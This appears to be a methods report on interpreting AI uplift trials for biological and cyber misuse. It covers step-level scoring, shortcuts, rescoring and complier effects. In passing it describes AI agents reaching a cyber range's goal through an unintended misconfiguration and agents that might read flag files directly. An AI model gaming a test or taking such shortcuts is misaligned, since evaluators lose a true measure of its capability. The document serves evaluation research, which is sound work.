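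Whether unnecessary steps should count as errors depends on the purpose. *From Interaction to Demonstration Quality in Virtual Reality* (2026) argues that they are errors when the goal is to train a robot on perfect examples, but that researchers who study behaviour should treat them separately. In an uplift trial, unnecessary steps take time and might get a real attacker noticed, but they do not make the route invalid. The paper also notes that two sequences with a distance of zero can still differ in timing, so researchers need to report durations as well.

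The ratio in the last column adapts an efficiency measure from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, which divides the number of actions by the minimum needed to reach the participant's own solution. Here the minimum is the shortest valid route, so a ratio below one means that the participant finished in fewer steps than the experts thought possible. Such a session is worth reviewing, but the ratio flags both AJF and AF, as would a rule that every route must include E. A reviewer has to understand step J to recognize that AJF is a discovery and AF is a shortcut.

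Incomplete records can also make participants seem to have skipped steps they completed. If a participant carried out steps B to E on paper or at a laboratory bench that no camera covered, the log contains only steps A and F. This can bias the comparison between the arms, because a chatbot's own searches don't appear in the participant's log, while the same searches by a control participant do. People in the AI arm could then seem to skip steps that the chatbot did for them. Adding the chatbot's actions to the sequence, labelled as the chatbot's, avoids most of this bias.

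### Reviewing routes that nobody foresaw

AISI recently tested AI agents on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route into it, so the test had no reference path. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models reached the goal in every completed run and devised new techniques. A misconfiguration also gave them an easier start than the designers had intended.

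Reviewers could reasonably disagree about those runs. Real networks also contain misconfigurations, so a route that exploits one might well work elsewhere. But success by that route is weaker evidence about networks without the mistake, which the designers wanted to test. Also, nobody monitored the network or responded to the attack. The test involved no human participants and did not measure uplift, but a trial with capable participants would face the same difficulty in judging such runs.

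For each unforeseen route, a colleague can write a short, neutral description that leaves out the participant's arm and whether they succeeded. Two experts then judge the route's plausibility separately, giving reasons for their judgements, and may answer "cannot tell". The team measures their agreement as it would for any other code. If the experts disagree about whether the route would work outside the trial, the best way to settle it is to remove the suspicious feature from the test environment and try the route again.

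To test the experts' judgement, the team can mix in some failed routes and a few reference paths, all written in the same neutral style. If the experts reject a third of the reference paths, their standards are too strict. Once the experts accept a new route, the team should add it to the map and rescore both arms, because a control participant may have taken the same route without anyone noticing.

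### The Active Site step ladders

Step records can add information when few participants finish, as in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues divided four of the five laboratory tasks into 22 steps. Cloning had seven steps, while growing cells, producing a virus and measuring RNA had five each. In each of the four tasks, the first step was participants reporting that they had begun, and the last was success. For three of the tasks, the second and third steps were requesting any materials and requesting the correct ones.

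The AI arm led on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of cloning. The team also used the highest step each participant reached to estimate, for each task, the odds that someone with AI would get further than someone without it. The probability that AI had a positive effect ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%. But the lead did not extend to completing the full core sequence.

The lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks. If each step were an independent coin toss, one arm would lead on at least 21 of them only about once in 180,000 trials. But the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the four before it, so an early lead tends to persist. The same people attempted all the tasks, and they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. It would be fairer to describe the results as four related comparisons. The probability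 for each comparison measures how likely it is that AI helped at all, not how much it helped. With the team's weak prior assumptions, a probability of 80.9% is roughly equivalent to a one-sided p-value of 0.19, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

The counts below follow from the published success rates. Hong and colleagues preregistered the milestones but describe the analysis of the 22 steps as exploratory.

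| Task | Reached milestone, AI arm (77 people) | Reached milestone, control arm (76 people) | Succeeded, AI arm | Succeeded, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 58 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning | 22 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production | 10 | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 14 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

In cloning, the AI arm's lead reversed between the milestone (one acceptable product) and success (two perfect ones). Participants with AI had about 1.3 times the control arm's odds of reaching the milestone, but about 0.8 times its odds of success. The team's model assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step, so its single figure for cloning averages across the steps and doesn't show the reversal. With counts this small, the reversal could be due to chance.

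Virus production has a different problem. In the AI arm, fourteen people succeeded but only ten reached a milestone that was supposed to come earlier, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. This may be because the team lowered the standard for success after the trial. For the ladder, the team replaced the milestone with an easier version of the same measurement, and the AI arm, which had tied on the original, came out ahead. The easier threshold may well be the better one, but the change shows that a lead at a particular step can depend on where researchers set the threshold.

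Participants with AI made cloning requests sooner, but the requests were correct at similar rates in both arms. These requests are the clearest example of a step that measures activity more than progress. Participants chose from an inventory that included irrelevant items, so they could reach the "requested materials" step by guessing. They could also reach it by following a chatbot that confidently recommended the wrong item. In the trial, a wrong request meant filling in a form and losing some time, whereas a real attacker might lose money, wait for a delivery or attract a supplier's attention. Counting wrong requests as well as correct ones would help distinguish people who understood the task from people who kept trying.

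The evidence of faster progress is stronger for growing cells. Participants in the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed a median of three attempts, compared with four among controls. The six-day figure counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study period, so it reflects the AI arm's higher success rate as well as its greater speed.

None of this shows that participants would have chosen this route themselves. The trial set the objectives and supplied the inventory, so the designers made most of the strategic decisions. For safety, they also kept the tasks separate, so participants never had to use the output of one task in the next. The ladders are good evidence of how far people progressed along a given route, but they provide little evidence of whether a novice would find it or could follow it from start to finish.

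### Skill and persistence in the RAND cyber trial

Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' larger gains on the first questions of each attack "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from an "execution" boost, which would help equally with every task. Onboarding uplift could reflect better skills, more motivation to continue, or both.

The pattern may have a simpler explanation. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, and if hardly anyone in either arm can answer the last questions, AI has little room to make a visible difference there. Reporting success among the people who attempted each question would help, but those groups are not comparable between arms. If AI gets weaker participants past the first question, the AI arm will have more weak participants at the second.

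A skilled participant and a persistent one can get nearly identical scores. In the invented example below, each attempt at a question has the same chance of success, and people who keep failing give up after a fixed number of attempts.

| Group | Chance of success per attempt | Maximum attempts | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 10% | 2 | 19% |
| AI doubles skill | 20% | 2 | 36% |
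| AI doubles persistence | 10% | 4 | 34% |

An event log that records every attempt would easily distinguish the last two rows. Skill should raise the success rate on the first attempt, while persistence should lead people to make more attempts after a failure and give up later. Coders also need to check whether each attempt tries something new, because resubmitting the same wrong answer is persistence that doesn't help. Chat logs can show whether participants asked for explanations and whether the chatbot encouraged them to continue, though one reply may both explain and encourage.

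Changes to the design would give stronger evidence than logs alone. Researchers could require everyone to work on the first question for a fixed time, which would remove much of the difference in persistence. They could also offer half of the control group a bonus for each serious attempt. If the bonus closed most of the gap with the AI arm, motivation would be the likely cause. A later question without AI would test whether participants had learned anything, as long as researchers still used the log to count attempts.

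The trial's speed results weakly suggest that AI improved participants' skill and not just their persistence. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Persistence alone should not make people faster, and it might raise the average time because slower participants would keep going until they finished. But the differences were not statistically significant, and they cover only the people who finished.

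If AI mainly supplies skill, a safeguard has to withhold the useful information. But if it mainly keeps people trying, a safeguard that is merely tedious might deter many of them, and a patient friend or an online forum could provide similar uplift. Aguirre and colleagues advise security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

The early-stage finding applies to the chatbots of 2025. A novice using an agent like those Sperisen and colleagues tested may not need to master the first questions. Onboarding would instead mean installing the program, which Sperisen and colleagues think some non-technical users may still find daunting.

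### Comparing participants with real offenders

Experts who have never watched an offender at work may misjudge what a person with a given level of skill would do. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, provides unusually direct evidence of how offenders work. Talos analysed prompt logs and other files that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on their users' computers.

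People used AI for three kinds of task: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations such as fraud, and looking for security flaws, often in the hope of a reward from the affected company. The users ranged from novices to advanced practitioners. Novices could produce tools that technically worked but struggled to fix or improve them, while advanced users built far more capable systems.

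Several of these people would be hard to place on a single scale of skill. Cisco Talos judged one of them to be an intermediate-to-advanced operator of bulk email but a novice-to-intermediate programmer. It inferred this from what the person understood, what they handed over to the AI and which mistakes they accepted. Someone like this doesn't clearly fit either group in a trial that sorts participants into "novice" and "technical". Experts who write reference paths for a typical novice may also leave out routes that such a person would find easy.

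Many users stated only the result they wanted and left the method to the AI. This is apparently common among real attackers, and competitors in the hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied often did it too, though a rater might see it as lazy or incoherent and therefore unrealistic. When people delegate this much, their strategy may appear only in the agent's action record, so raters need that record to judge whether the work was coherent.

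Offenders can also choose their targets, which trial participants usually can't. One operator worked through a list of 9,180 potential targets with no clear sector or country in common, and collected data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. In a trial with a single assigned target, the same person would almost certainly count as a failure. Giving up quickly on a difficult target may be sensible for someone with thousands of others to try. A trial with one target can therefore underestimate what an opportunist would achieve, although it may be a reasonable model of someone who wants to attack a particular organisation.

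However, the sample is heavily biased. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the hackers accidentally exposed the files online through failures in their own security. Suppose 20% of offenders are careful and 1% of them expose their logs, compared with 10% of the careless ones. Out of 1,000 offenders, the sample would then include 2 careful ones and 80 careless ones, so careful offenders would make up only about 2% of it. Cisco Talos did find advanced users, so careless hackers can still be skilled, but the most cautious ones are probably missing.

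The sample probably over-represents people who work with agents, because coding tools often keep logs on the user's computer, while using a chatbot in a browser may leave much less behind. It also contains nobody who decided against using AI. Cisco Talos chose its case studies to cover a wide range of behaviour, so their proportions do not show how common each kind is. In one case it had no conversation, only instruction files, tools and output. In others it could not tell whether the person was a criminal or a legitimate security tester.

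A sample of recovered logs can show that a behaviour exists but not how often it occurs. If a trial participant behaves like someone in the logs, raters have a good reason not to call that behaviour implausible. But a strategy's absence from the logs does not show that it is implausible, because people who use a patient and careful strategy may not leave their files online.

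## Finding shortcuts that exist only in the trial

A real attacker has to make something work, while a trial participant only has to satisfy a scorer, which is sometimes easier. To decide whether a success came from a shortcut, reviewers can ask whether the action would have helped if the trial's materials, scorer and rules had not existed. Finding the trial's exact question and answer on a website counts as a shortcut, because a real project has no set question to look up. Finding a general guide to the technique does not, because the guide would be just as useful outside the trial.

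Using the equipment in a laboratory trial should not count as a shortcut, even though a literal reading of the test would flag everyone who did so, because the equipment stands in for a laboratory that a real person would also need. Reviewers should therefore imagine replacing each item with its real counterpart and ask whether the action would still help. Using a pipette would still help, but choosing from a list of four possible answers would not, because the list has no real counterpart.

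Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on the action, not the participant's honesty. Guessing from a list is a shortcut even though it breaks no rule. If a control participant secretly uses a chatbot, that breaks the rules but isn't a shortcut, because a chatbot would also help a real attacker.

### Six types of shortcut and their traces

| Action | Why it would not help outside the trial | Trace in the logs | Innocent explanation of the trace |
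|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a published answer | A real project has no set question with a published answer | A search for the question's exact wording, then a visit to a page that contains the answer | The participant wanted background reading and ignored the answer |
| Guessing among options | Real problems don't come with a list of options | A correct answer with no preceding work | The participant already knew the answer or worked on paper |
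| Repeated submission | No scorer reports whether an attempt is right | Many submissions in quick succession, each slightly different | The participant was correcting typing or formatting errors |
| Reading hints in supplied materials | The trial's designers wrote or selected the materials | A search for a term that appears only in the task files, followed by the answer | The participant read the instructions carefully |
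| Sharing solutions | Nobody else would have just solved the same assigned problem | Two submissions with the same unusual mistake | Both participants used the same web page or chatbot |
| Using an unintended fault in a practice network | The fault comes from the way the designers built the exercise | The participant reaches the goal without the expected steps | The route would also work on real networks, or the log is incomplete |

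A correct answer with no preceding work is especially weak evidence of a guess in the AI arm, where a participant may have needed only one prompt. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied a hacking competition in which participants could use AI. A language model classified 29 of 48 conversations as ones in which the AI led the problem-solving, and these averaged fewer than two rounds. Human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 labels they checked. Short conversations are apparently normal, so a reviewer should check whether the AI's reply contained the answer before suspecting a guess.

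Guessing leaves almost no trace, but researchers can calculate how often it should succeed. Some benchmarks in the Scale and SecureBio study asked participants to pick out every correct statement from a list. Zhang and colleagues describe lists of 4 to 10 statements, for which a blind guess has between a 1 in 16 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being entirely right. On one such benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, controls scored 5.1% and participants with AI scored 27.7%. If most of the test's lists were short, guessing could account for a good part of the controls' score but very little of the AI arm's.

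Suppose, for illustration, that people who didn't know an answer guessed correctly 3% of the time. The share of answers that participants really knew would then be about 2% in the control arm and 25% in the AI arm, and the ratio between the arms would rise from about 5 to about 12. Even a little lucky guessing can change the ratio a lot when the control arm rarely succeeds.

Repeated submission is a shortcut only if the feedback comes from the scorer. The Active Site trial allowed unlimited attempts at each task, which is realistic for growing cells because their survival doesn't depend on the scoring. The RNA measurement task was more vulnerable. Participants had to report a concentration within a factor of two of the true value, so one guess covers a fourfold range. If they had only had to submit a number and were told whether it passed, five well-spaced guesses would have covered a thousandfold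 range. Hong and colleagues prevented this by requiring the instrument's raw data files, which staff then checked.

### When an unexpected route is a legitimate attack

Faults in practice networks are the hardest type to judge, because real networks have faults too. Suppose the designers of a network want participants to find a flaw in a web application, but one participant instead logs in to an administrator's account with a default password that the designers forgot to change. This is a legitimate attack, even though it skips most of the exercise and the designers may well want to disqualify it. People also forget to change default passwords on real systems, and an attacker would sensibly try them, so the login would have helped outside the trial.

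The same login would be a shortcut if the participant had found the password in the trial's welcome pack. Reading the answer in a file that the scoring program had left on the machine would also be a shortcut, since real targets have no scoring program.

The team can count getting in with the default password as a success in the main result and report separately how many people used the intended route, because using the password does not show that someone can find a flaw in an application.

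A hard case arose in RAND's tests of AI agents, when one model built on another's earlier progress. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a possible real-world threat, since agents might exploit systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an earlier attack. On this view the action passes the test. But a real attacker would find such a system only occasionally, so a success that relies on one should not count towards an estimate of how often novices succeed.

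### Leaked questions in the Scale and SecureBio study

Participants found questions online from two benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research. Zhang and colleagues had given every benchmark a code name to discourage cheating. The code names would have stopped participants from searching for a benchmark by name, but not from searching for the wording of a question.

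The team stopped collecting data for Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more from the other benchmarks. The staff collecting the data had not seen the results, so they probably did not stop because they disliked them. But stopping early does not fix the answers already collected.

For LAB-Bench, the team continued and asked participants not to look at the answers. This took less work and kept more data, but participants also learned from the instruction that the answers could be found.

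The leak could have affected one of the paper's more surprising results. AI models working alone generally outscored novices using them, but on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone and 0.107 for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured tasks. Another possible explanation is that some participants found answers online, which a model responding to a single prompt could not do.

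Two answers copied from a website would have been enough to lift the score above the best model's. The study used 18 questions from this benchmark, so a score of 0.278 means five correct answers. Without two of them, the score would be 0.167. There is no direct evidence that anyone copied an answer, and the paper's explanation may be right, but the result depends on too few answers to support a general claim about working with AI.

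If answers to trial questions have leaked, a good way to handle it is to remove questions rather than participants. Someone who has not seen the results can search for the exact wording of every question and list those with answers online. The team then reports the results with and without the listed questions. The comparison remains fair because both arms lose the same questions, regardless of what any participant did.

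Writing new questions prevents the problem but costs more. The organisers of the hacking competition that Tang and colleagues studied had every challenge written for the event, with support from a security firm, so no answers to those exact challenges could have been online beforehand and no AI model could have memorised them. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges during the competition. A trial team could run agents on its own questions during the pilot and check their logs for shortcuts, which would be much cheaper than discovering them through participants.

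### The supplied paper and the Active Site inventory

On the virology design problem where AI did not help, the trial gave both arms the key paper and up to two hours to study it before six further parts. The paper would also help someone outside the trial, but they would first have to know it was the right one to read.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that supplying the paper hid AI's advantage, and tests of models working alone support this. The models did not receive the paper, but they had web access and consistently found suitable virology literature. AI could therefore probably have found the source for a novice, but the trial made this unnecessary by supplying it.

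But refusals could also explain this. When the team ran four models on this task, two of them refused most or all of the prompts. If participants met similar refusals, the AI arm may have received little help with anything. A single cause also fits poorly with the results across the six parts, since the AI arm did much better on the fourth while the controls did better on the second, third and fifth. Only about 15 people attempted the task, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

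Every participant had the paper, so rescoring cannot measure any advantage AI would have given in finding it. A future trial could give the paper to a random half of each arm. If AI helped only the participants without the paper, this would be strong evidence that its main contribution was finding the source. Those participants' chat and search logs would also show how long each arm took to find it.

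Participants in the Active Site trial had to do much more of the search themselves. Hong and colleagues gave them only high-level objectives, with no laboratory protocols or advice on which materials to use. The inventory they chose from included irrelevant reagents, so they could not tell what they needed just by looking at its contents.

Even so, an inventory is a hint, because participants can rule out everything that isn't on it. For molecular cloning, participants received the sequences of 17 ready-made DNA fragments and had to choose among them. For measuring RNA, they chose one pair of primers (short pieces of DNA that the test requires) from three candidates, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right. Limiting the choices was a reasonable compromise, since an open-ended search for materials would have taken longer and might have been less safe.

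A pilot can measure how much an inventory reveals about the correct choices. The team asks a few novices to choose materials from the list without doing any research. If they choose correctly more often than chance, the names or descriptions are probably too helpful.

### A competition that required logs

The competition that Xi and colleagues studied shows how organisers can check for shortcuts when the answers are easy to obtain. It ran in 2025 across the United States and Canada, the Middle East and North Africa, and India. In the main track, 75 teams registered, 38 took part and 22 made valid submissions. Teams had ten days to find the flags (hidden strings of text) in 16 challenges. The challenge files included the correct flags so that teams could verify their work, so a correct flag alone was little evidence that a team had solved the challenge.

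The organisers therefore required evidence of the work. Teams that used a chatbot submitted their full conversations, and teams that used autonomous agents submitted the agents' code and unedited records of their actions. Teams that used both submitted both kinds of record. Judges checked whether each flag followed from the recorded steps, and gave a challenge zero if a correct flag appeared without an explanation. The organisers also banned published solutions. They awarded only 30% of the marks for solving challenges and 50% for creativity, so teams had less to gain from copying.

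The logs let the judges check who had done the work and whether a flag was justified. Over 2024 and 2025, the judges found eight invalid submissions. One would have looked like a competent solution to a judge who skimmed the log. The team's program carried out several correct steps towards breaking a code, but its last line printed a flag that someone had already typed in instead of calculating it.

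The judges could not tell whether that flag came from a published solution or whether the team had calculated it in an earlier run and pasted it in. The second explanation is quite plausible, because 18 of the 22 teams with valid submissions solved the same challenge. Giving no marks was fair in a competition whose teams knew the rules, but an uplift trial that treated every unexplained answer as a failure would miss some real successes. Researchers should put these answers in a separate "unverified" category and calculate the trial's result twice, counting them once as successes and once as failures.

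In another invalid submission, a person broke the rules without using a shortcut, by giving detailed hints to an agent that was supposed to work alone. Xi and colleagues reasonably excluded the run from their analysis of agents, since the hints made it unclear what the agent had discovered itself. But a real attacker could also give hints to an agent, so an uplift trial should count the success and credit the person with part of the work.

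Logs that participants submit are not conclusive, because someone could read a published solution and then stage a conversation in which they appear to discover it. This is harder when the researchers' own server records the chats, as in the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, but its records would still not show what the person had read elsewhere. AI agents may also look for the answer in the files they receive. In the beginners' track, 14 of 18 teams built safeguards into their agents, including blocks on reading the flag directly. The logs therefore need to show which files an agent opened as well as which commands it ran.

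Researchers running an uplift trial should be careful about copying the rule that undocumented successes don't count. People in the AI arm can export a chat in seconds, while controls may have to reconstruct hours of searching from memory. Some controls would lose legitimate successes through poor record-keeping, which would make AI look more helpful than it was. Automatic recording in both arms avoids most of this problem.

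### Rescoring the results

Once reviewers have identified the shortcuts, the team has to decide how to handle them. Suppose a trial has 50 people in each arm. In the AI arm, 20 succeed, 5 of them by a shortcut, and in the control arm, 12 succeed, 6 of them by a shortcut.

| Treatment of shortcuts | AI arm | Control arm | Difference in points | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, as scored | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 16 | −2 to 34 | 1.7 |
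| Failures | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 18 | 2 to 34 | 2.5 |
| Participants excluded | 15 of 45 (33%) | 6 of 44 (14%) | 20 | 3 to 37 | 2.4 |

When shortcuts no longer count as successes, the difference barely changes, but the ratio rises by almost half. The interval includes zero under the original scoring but not after rescoring, so a team that chose between them after seeing the results could justify whichever gave the finding it wanted.

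Each row depends on a different assumption about how the 11 shortcut-takers would have done without the shortcut. Keeping the original scores means assuming that all of them would have succeeded anyway, while counting them as failures means assuming that none would have. Excluding them gives the same answer as assuming that they would have succeeded at the same rate as everyone else in their arm.

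The true difference could fall outside the range covered by the three rows. If the 5 people in the AI arm would have failed and the 6 controls would have succeeded, the difference is 15 minus 12 successes, or 6 points. In the reverse case, it is 20 minus 6, or 28 points. These extremes are unlikely, but a team that reported only the range from 16 to 20 points would overstate its certainty.

Process evidence can narrow the wider range. For example, a control participant who completed most of a valid route before finding the answer online was more likely to have succeeded without it than one who searched for the question's wording in the first minute. Saved drafts are particularly useful because reviewers can score the last version from before the shortcut.

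### Why exclusion breaks randomisation

Excluding cases in which people took a shortcut can make the two arms less comparable. Random assignment makes the arms comparable only as whole groups, but people choose whether to take a shortcut after assignment, and AI access may influence their choice.

Suppose AI has no effect, and 10 of the 50 people in each arm succeed by legitimate means. Ten struggling people in the control arm search for the question and copy the answer, while struggling people in the AI arm ask the chatbot and still fail. Excluding those ten people leaves 10 successes among 40 in the control arm, or 25%, compared with 20% in the AI arm. AI appears to reduce success by 5 percentage points, only because the exclusion removed struggling participants from one arm and kept them in the other.

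Counting the shortcut-takers as failures gives both arms a score of 20%, which is correct in this example. This approach can also be wrong, because some shortcut-takers might have succeeded without the shortcut. But it keeps everyone in their assigned arm, and its result is easy to interpret as the share of each arm that succeeded without a shortcut. It is therefore usually the best choice for the main rescored result, reported alongside the original scores.

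### Blinded adjudication and a rule set in advance

Reviewers should decide which successes were shortcuts without knowing the participant's arm. A reviewer who expects AI to help may see a sudden correct answer as skill in the AI arm and as copying in the control arm. In the invented trial, reclassifying three of the six shortcuts in the control arm as legitimate would reduce the rescored difference from 18 points to 12.

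Chat logs make it difficult to blind reviewers fully, but reviewers can work from neutral descriptions, as they would for unforeseen routes. The descriptions should state whether the source contained the trial's exact question, because the reviewers' decision often depends on this, but should omit whether the source was a chatbot or a website.

Physical results are much easier to assess blind. In the Active Site trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples. Samples from both arms were mixed before testing, so staff could not infer a participant's arm from the order in which samples arrived. These steps protected the pass/fail decision from bias, but they could not show how the participant had arrived at the method.

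The team should put the rule in the registered plan before the trial begins. The rule should include the deciding question, examples of each type of shortcut, the evidence reviewers need and how to treat unverified cases. The team can review unanticipated shortcuts in the same way as unforeseen routes.

Reviewers should examine every success. The invented trial has only 32, which two people could review in a few days. If they examined only suspicious cases, the result would depend on what made someone suspicious, and a control participant's search history might attract attention more easily than a long, fluent chat.

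## Using process measures to interpret the effect estimate

Once a team has decided which successes count, it has a difference between the arms and a large set of records of how people worked. Using the records to correct the difference, for example by dropping everyone who barely used the chatbot, would undo the randomisation, just as excluding people who took shortcuts does. The intention-to-treat estimate avoids this problem. Other estimates measure different effects, and each requires extra assumptions.

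### Which question each estimate answers

Drug researchers have the same difficulty with patients who stop taking their tablets. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets standards for drug trials, published a framework called ICH E9(R1). Under this framework, researchers should define their estimand, the exact effect they want to estimate, before they choose a calculation. The definition includes how they will handle intercurrent events, which are events after assignment that affect the outcome or its meaning. In an uplift trial, these include leaving early, ignoring the chatbot and secretly using one.

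When an event such as a shortcut occurs during a trial, researchers can count the outcome regardless (a treatment policy strategy) or estimate what it would have been without the event (a hypothetical strategy). They can also make the event part of the outcome, for example by counting shortcuts as failures, or study only the people who would behave in a certain way whichever arm they were in.

Hong and colleagues used a treatment policy strategy for success rates in the Active Site trial and a hypothetical strategy for time to success. In the time analysis, they followed people who left only until the day they left, which assumes that these people would otherwise have progressed like those who stayed. That assumption may be too optimistic for people who left because they were struggling.

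| Estimate | Question | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | How much does the offer of AI change success? | None about use, but the team needs everyone's outcome |
| Per-protocol | How much would AI change success if everyone followed the plan? | People who followed the plan in one arm resemble those who followed it in the other |
| Complier effect | How much does using AI change success among people who use it only if given access? | The offer affects success only through use, and nobody uses AI only when denied it |
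| Mediation | How much of the effect comes from one behaviour, such as making more attempts? | Nothing left out of the analysis affects both the behaviour and success |

In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer 33 guidelines for uplift trials. One is to use the intention-to-treat estimate as the main result and the complier effect as a sensitivity check. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials, but this one is standard advice in other fields.

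### A worked complier effect

In an invented trial with 100 people in each arm, 20 succeed in the arm given AI access and 12 in the control arm. According to the records, 80 people in the AI arm and 5 in the control arm used AI.

In 1996 Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin set out what researchers can learn from such figures about the effect of use. They classified people by what they would do under each assignment. The 5 controls who used AI would presumably have used it in either arm, and the 20 people who had access but didn't use it would not have used it as controls either. Random assignment gives both arms about the same mix, so the remaining 75 people in each arm, called compliers, use AI only if given access. Below is one split of successes that fits the totals.

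| Type of person | People per arm | Successes, AI arm | Successes, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in either arm | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Uses AI in neither arm | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses AI only if given access | 75 | 17 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 12 |

Assignment changes nothing for the first two types, so all eight extra successes must come from the 75 compliers:

complier effect = difference in success ÷ difference in use = 8 ÷ 0.75 = 10.7 percentage points

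A per-protocol analysis would drop the 20 non-users from the AI arm and the 5 users from the control arm. That leaves 19 successes among 80 people (23.8%) and 10 among 95 (10.5%), a difference of 13.2 points. This difference is too high, mainly because the AI arm loses its weak participants who never use AI while the control arm keeps similar people. Comparing users with non-users within the AI arm would inflate the estimate further, to almost 19 points, because only 1 of the 20 non-users succeeded.

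The complier effect estimate can also be wrong if the offer of AI affects success without any use, for instance because people try harder when they have a chatbot to fall back on. If two of the eight extra successes came from non-users who persisted for this reason, the true complier effect would be 6 ÷ 0.75, or 8 points. Researchers can partly check for this with records of effort. In the Active Site trial, participants in both arms reported similar effort and frustration, and 64 people in each arm met the attendance rule, so a large difference in motivation seems unlikely.

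The calculation also assumes that forbidding AI does not cause anyone to use it, which is probably close to true, and that participants do not share what they learn from a chatbot with people in the other arm. It depends on accurate records of use. If 15 controls had used AI and 10 of them had hidden it, the correct answer would be 8 ÷ 0.65, or 12.3 points.

Dividing by the difference in use makes the estimate larger but does not add evidence. With 100 people per arm, the 95% intervals for the 8-point difference (about −2 to 18) and the complier effect (about −3 to 24) both include zero.

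The complier effect also excludes the 5% who use AI whatever the rules, although a determined attacker may be more like them than like a volunteer who follows instructions. Kelly and colleagues suggest describing the estimate as the effect on participants who received and used AI, but that is accurate only if no controls used AI.

### Changing the definition of use

Suppose the team raises the threshold for use from one prompt to ten. Half of the AI arm and no controls now qualify as users, so the same formula gives 8 ÷ 0.50, or 16 points. The apparent effect of AI has grown by half, although the number of successes has not changed.

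The 16-point figure is correct only if people who sent fewer than ten prompts gained nothing from them, because the formula assigns all eight extra successes to the 50 heavier users. If all 75 compliers gained equally, the heavier users would account for about 5.3 of the extra successes and the 25 lighter users for about 2.7. The effect on heavier users would then be 10.7 points.

A stricter threshold makes the error obvious. If only 5% of the AI arm sent at least 100 prompts, the formula would give 8 ÷ 0.05, or 160 points, although nobody's chance of success can rise by more than 100 points.

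For this calculation, a team should therefore define use as sending any prompt about the task, because people who sent none could not have benefited from an answer. The team can describe heavier use separately. Kelly and colleagues suggest, for example, counting participants as compliant if they used the AI on more than 80% of tasks. This threshold describes adherence reasonably well, but it would inflate the complier effect if people who used the AI on 70% of tasks also benefited.

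In the Active Site trial, the definition of use hardly matters for the basic question. In the AI arm, 75 of 77 people used chatbots, while 4 of 76 controls reported using AI. Adjusting for use turns the 13.6-point difference in growing cells into a complier effect of about 14.7 points. On the three core tasks together, the AI arm was 1.4 points behind, or about 1.5 after adjustment. Non-use therefore cannot explain why the main result showed no benefit.

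### Estimating how AI helped

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect came through each route. Suppose AI raises the average number of attempts from two to three, and each additional attempt is associated with a 3-point higher success rate. A simple analysis would attribute 3 points of the 8-point effect to persistence and the other 5 to everything else, such as better advice.

The trial randomised access to AI, not the number of attempts. Motivated people may make more attempts and also work more carefully, which would exaggerate the contribution of persistence. People also stop once they succeed, so those with many attempts include many who kept failing, which would obscure that contribution. Detailed logs reduce these problems because a team can count attempts in which participants tried something new and ignore those made after success. However, logs cannot show who was more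 motivated to begin with.

A better approach is to randomise the behaviour as well, for example by paying a random half of each arm for serious attempts. Without such a design, mediation results are useful mainly for choosing what to test next.

### Heavier use in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues found no significant link between tokens per session and success at growing cells (odds ratio 1.39 per standard deviation of token use). They take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more use leads to better results.

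About 69% of the AI arm succeeded. From that rate, the estimated odds ratio of 1.39 implies success of about 75% for someone whose use was one standard deviation higher. The interval of 0.71 to 2.73 corresponds to success rates of about 61% to 86%, so heavy use could have been slightly harmful or very helpful. If 1.39 were the true odds ratio, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in six, and detecting it reliably would take more than 600 people with AI.

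The corresponding estimate for YouTube searches across both arms was 1.45 (interval 0.96 to 2.18). This is not statistically significant either, but both arms rated YouTube so highly that few people would take the result as evidence that the videos did not help.

A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not solve the problem that struggling participants may ask more questions. In the invented figures below, heavy use raises success by 10 points for everyone.

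| Participants | Heavy users who succeed | Light users who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the task easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Find the task hard | 15 of 30 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| All | 24 of 40 (60%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Heavy users do worse overall because most of them found the task hard. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that heavier AI use was harmful.

The bias could also go the other way. In the Active Site trial, people with higher scores on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of 1.91 per standard deviation. If they also used AI more, the token estimate would be too high. Adjusting for the reasoning score would help, though the team gave the test at the end of the trial and only 127 people took it.

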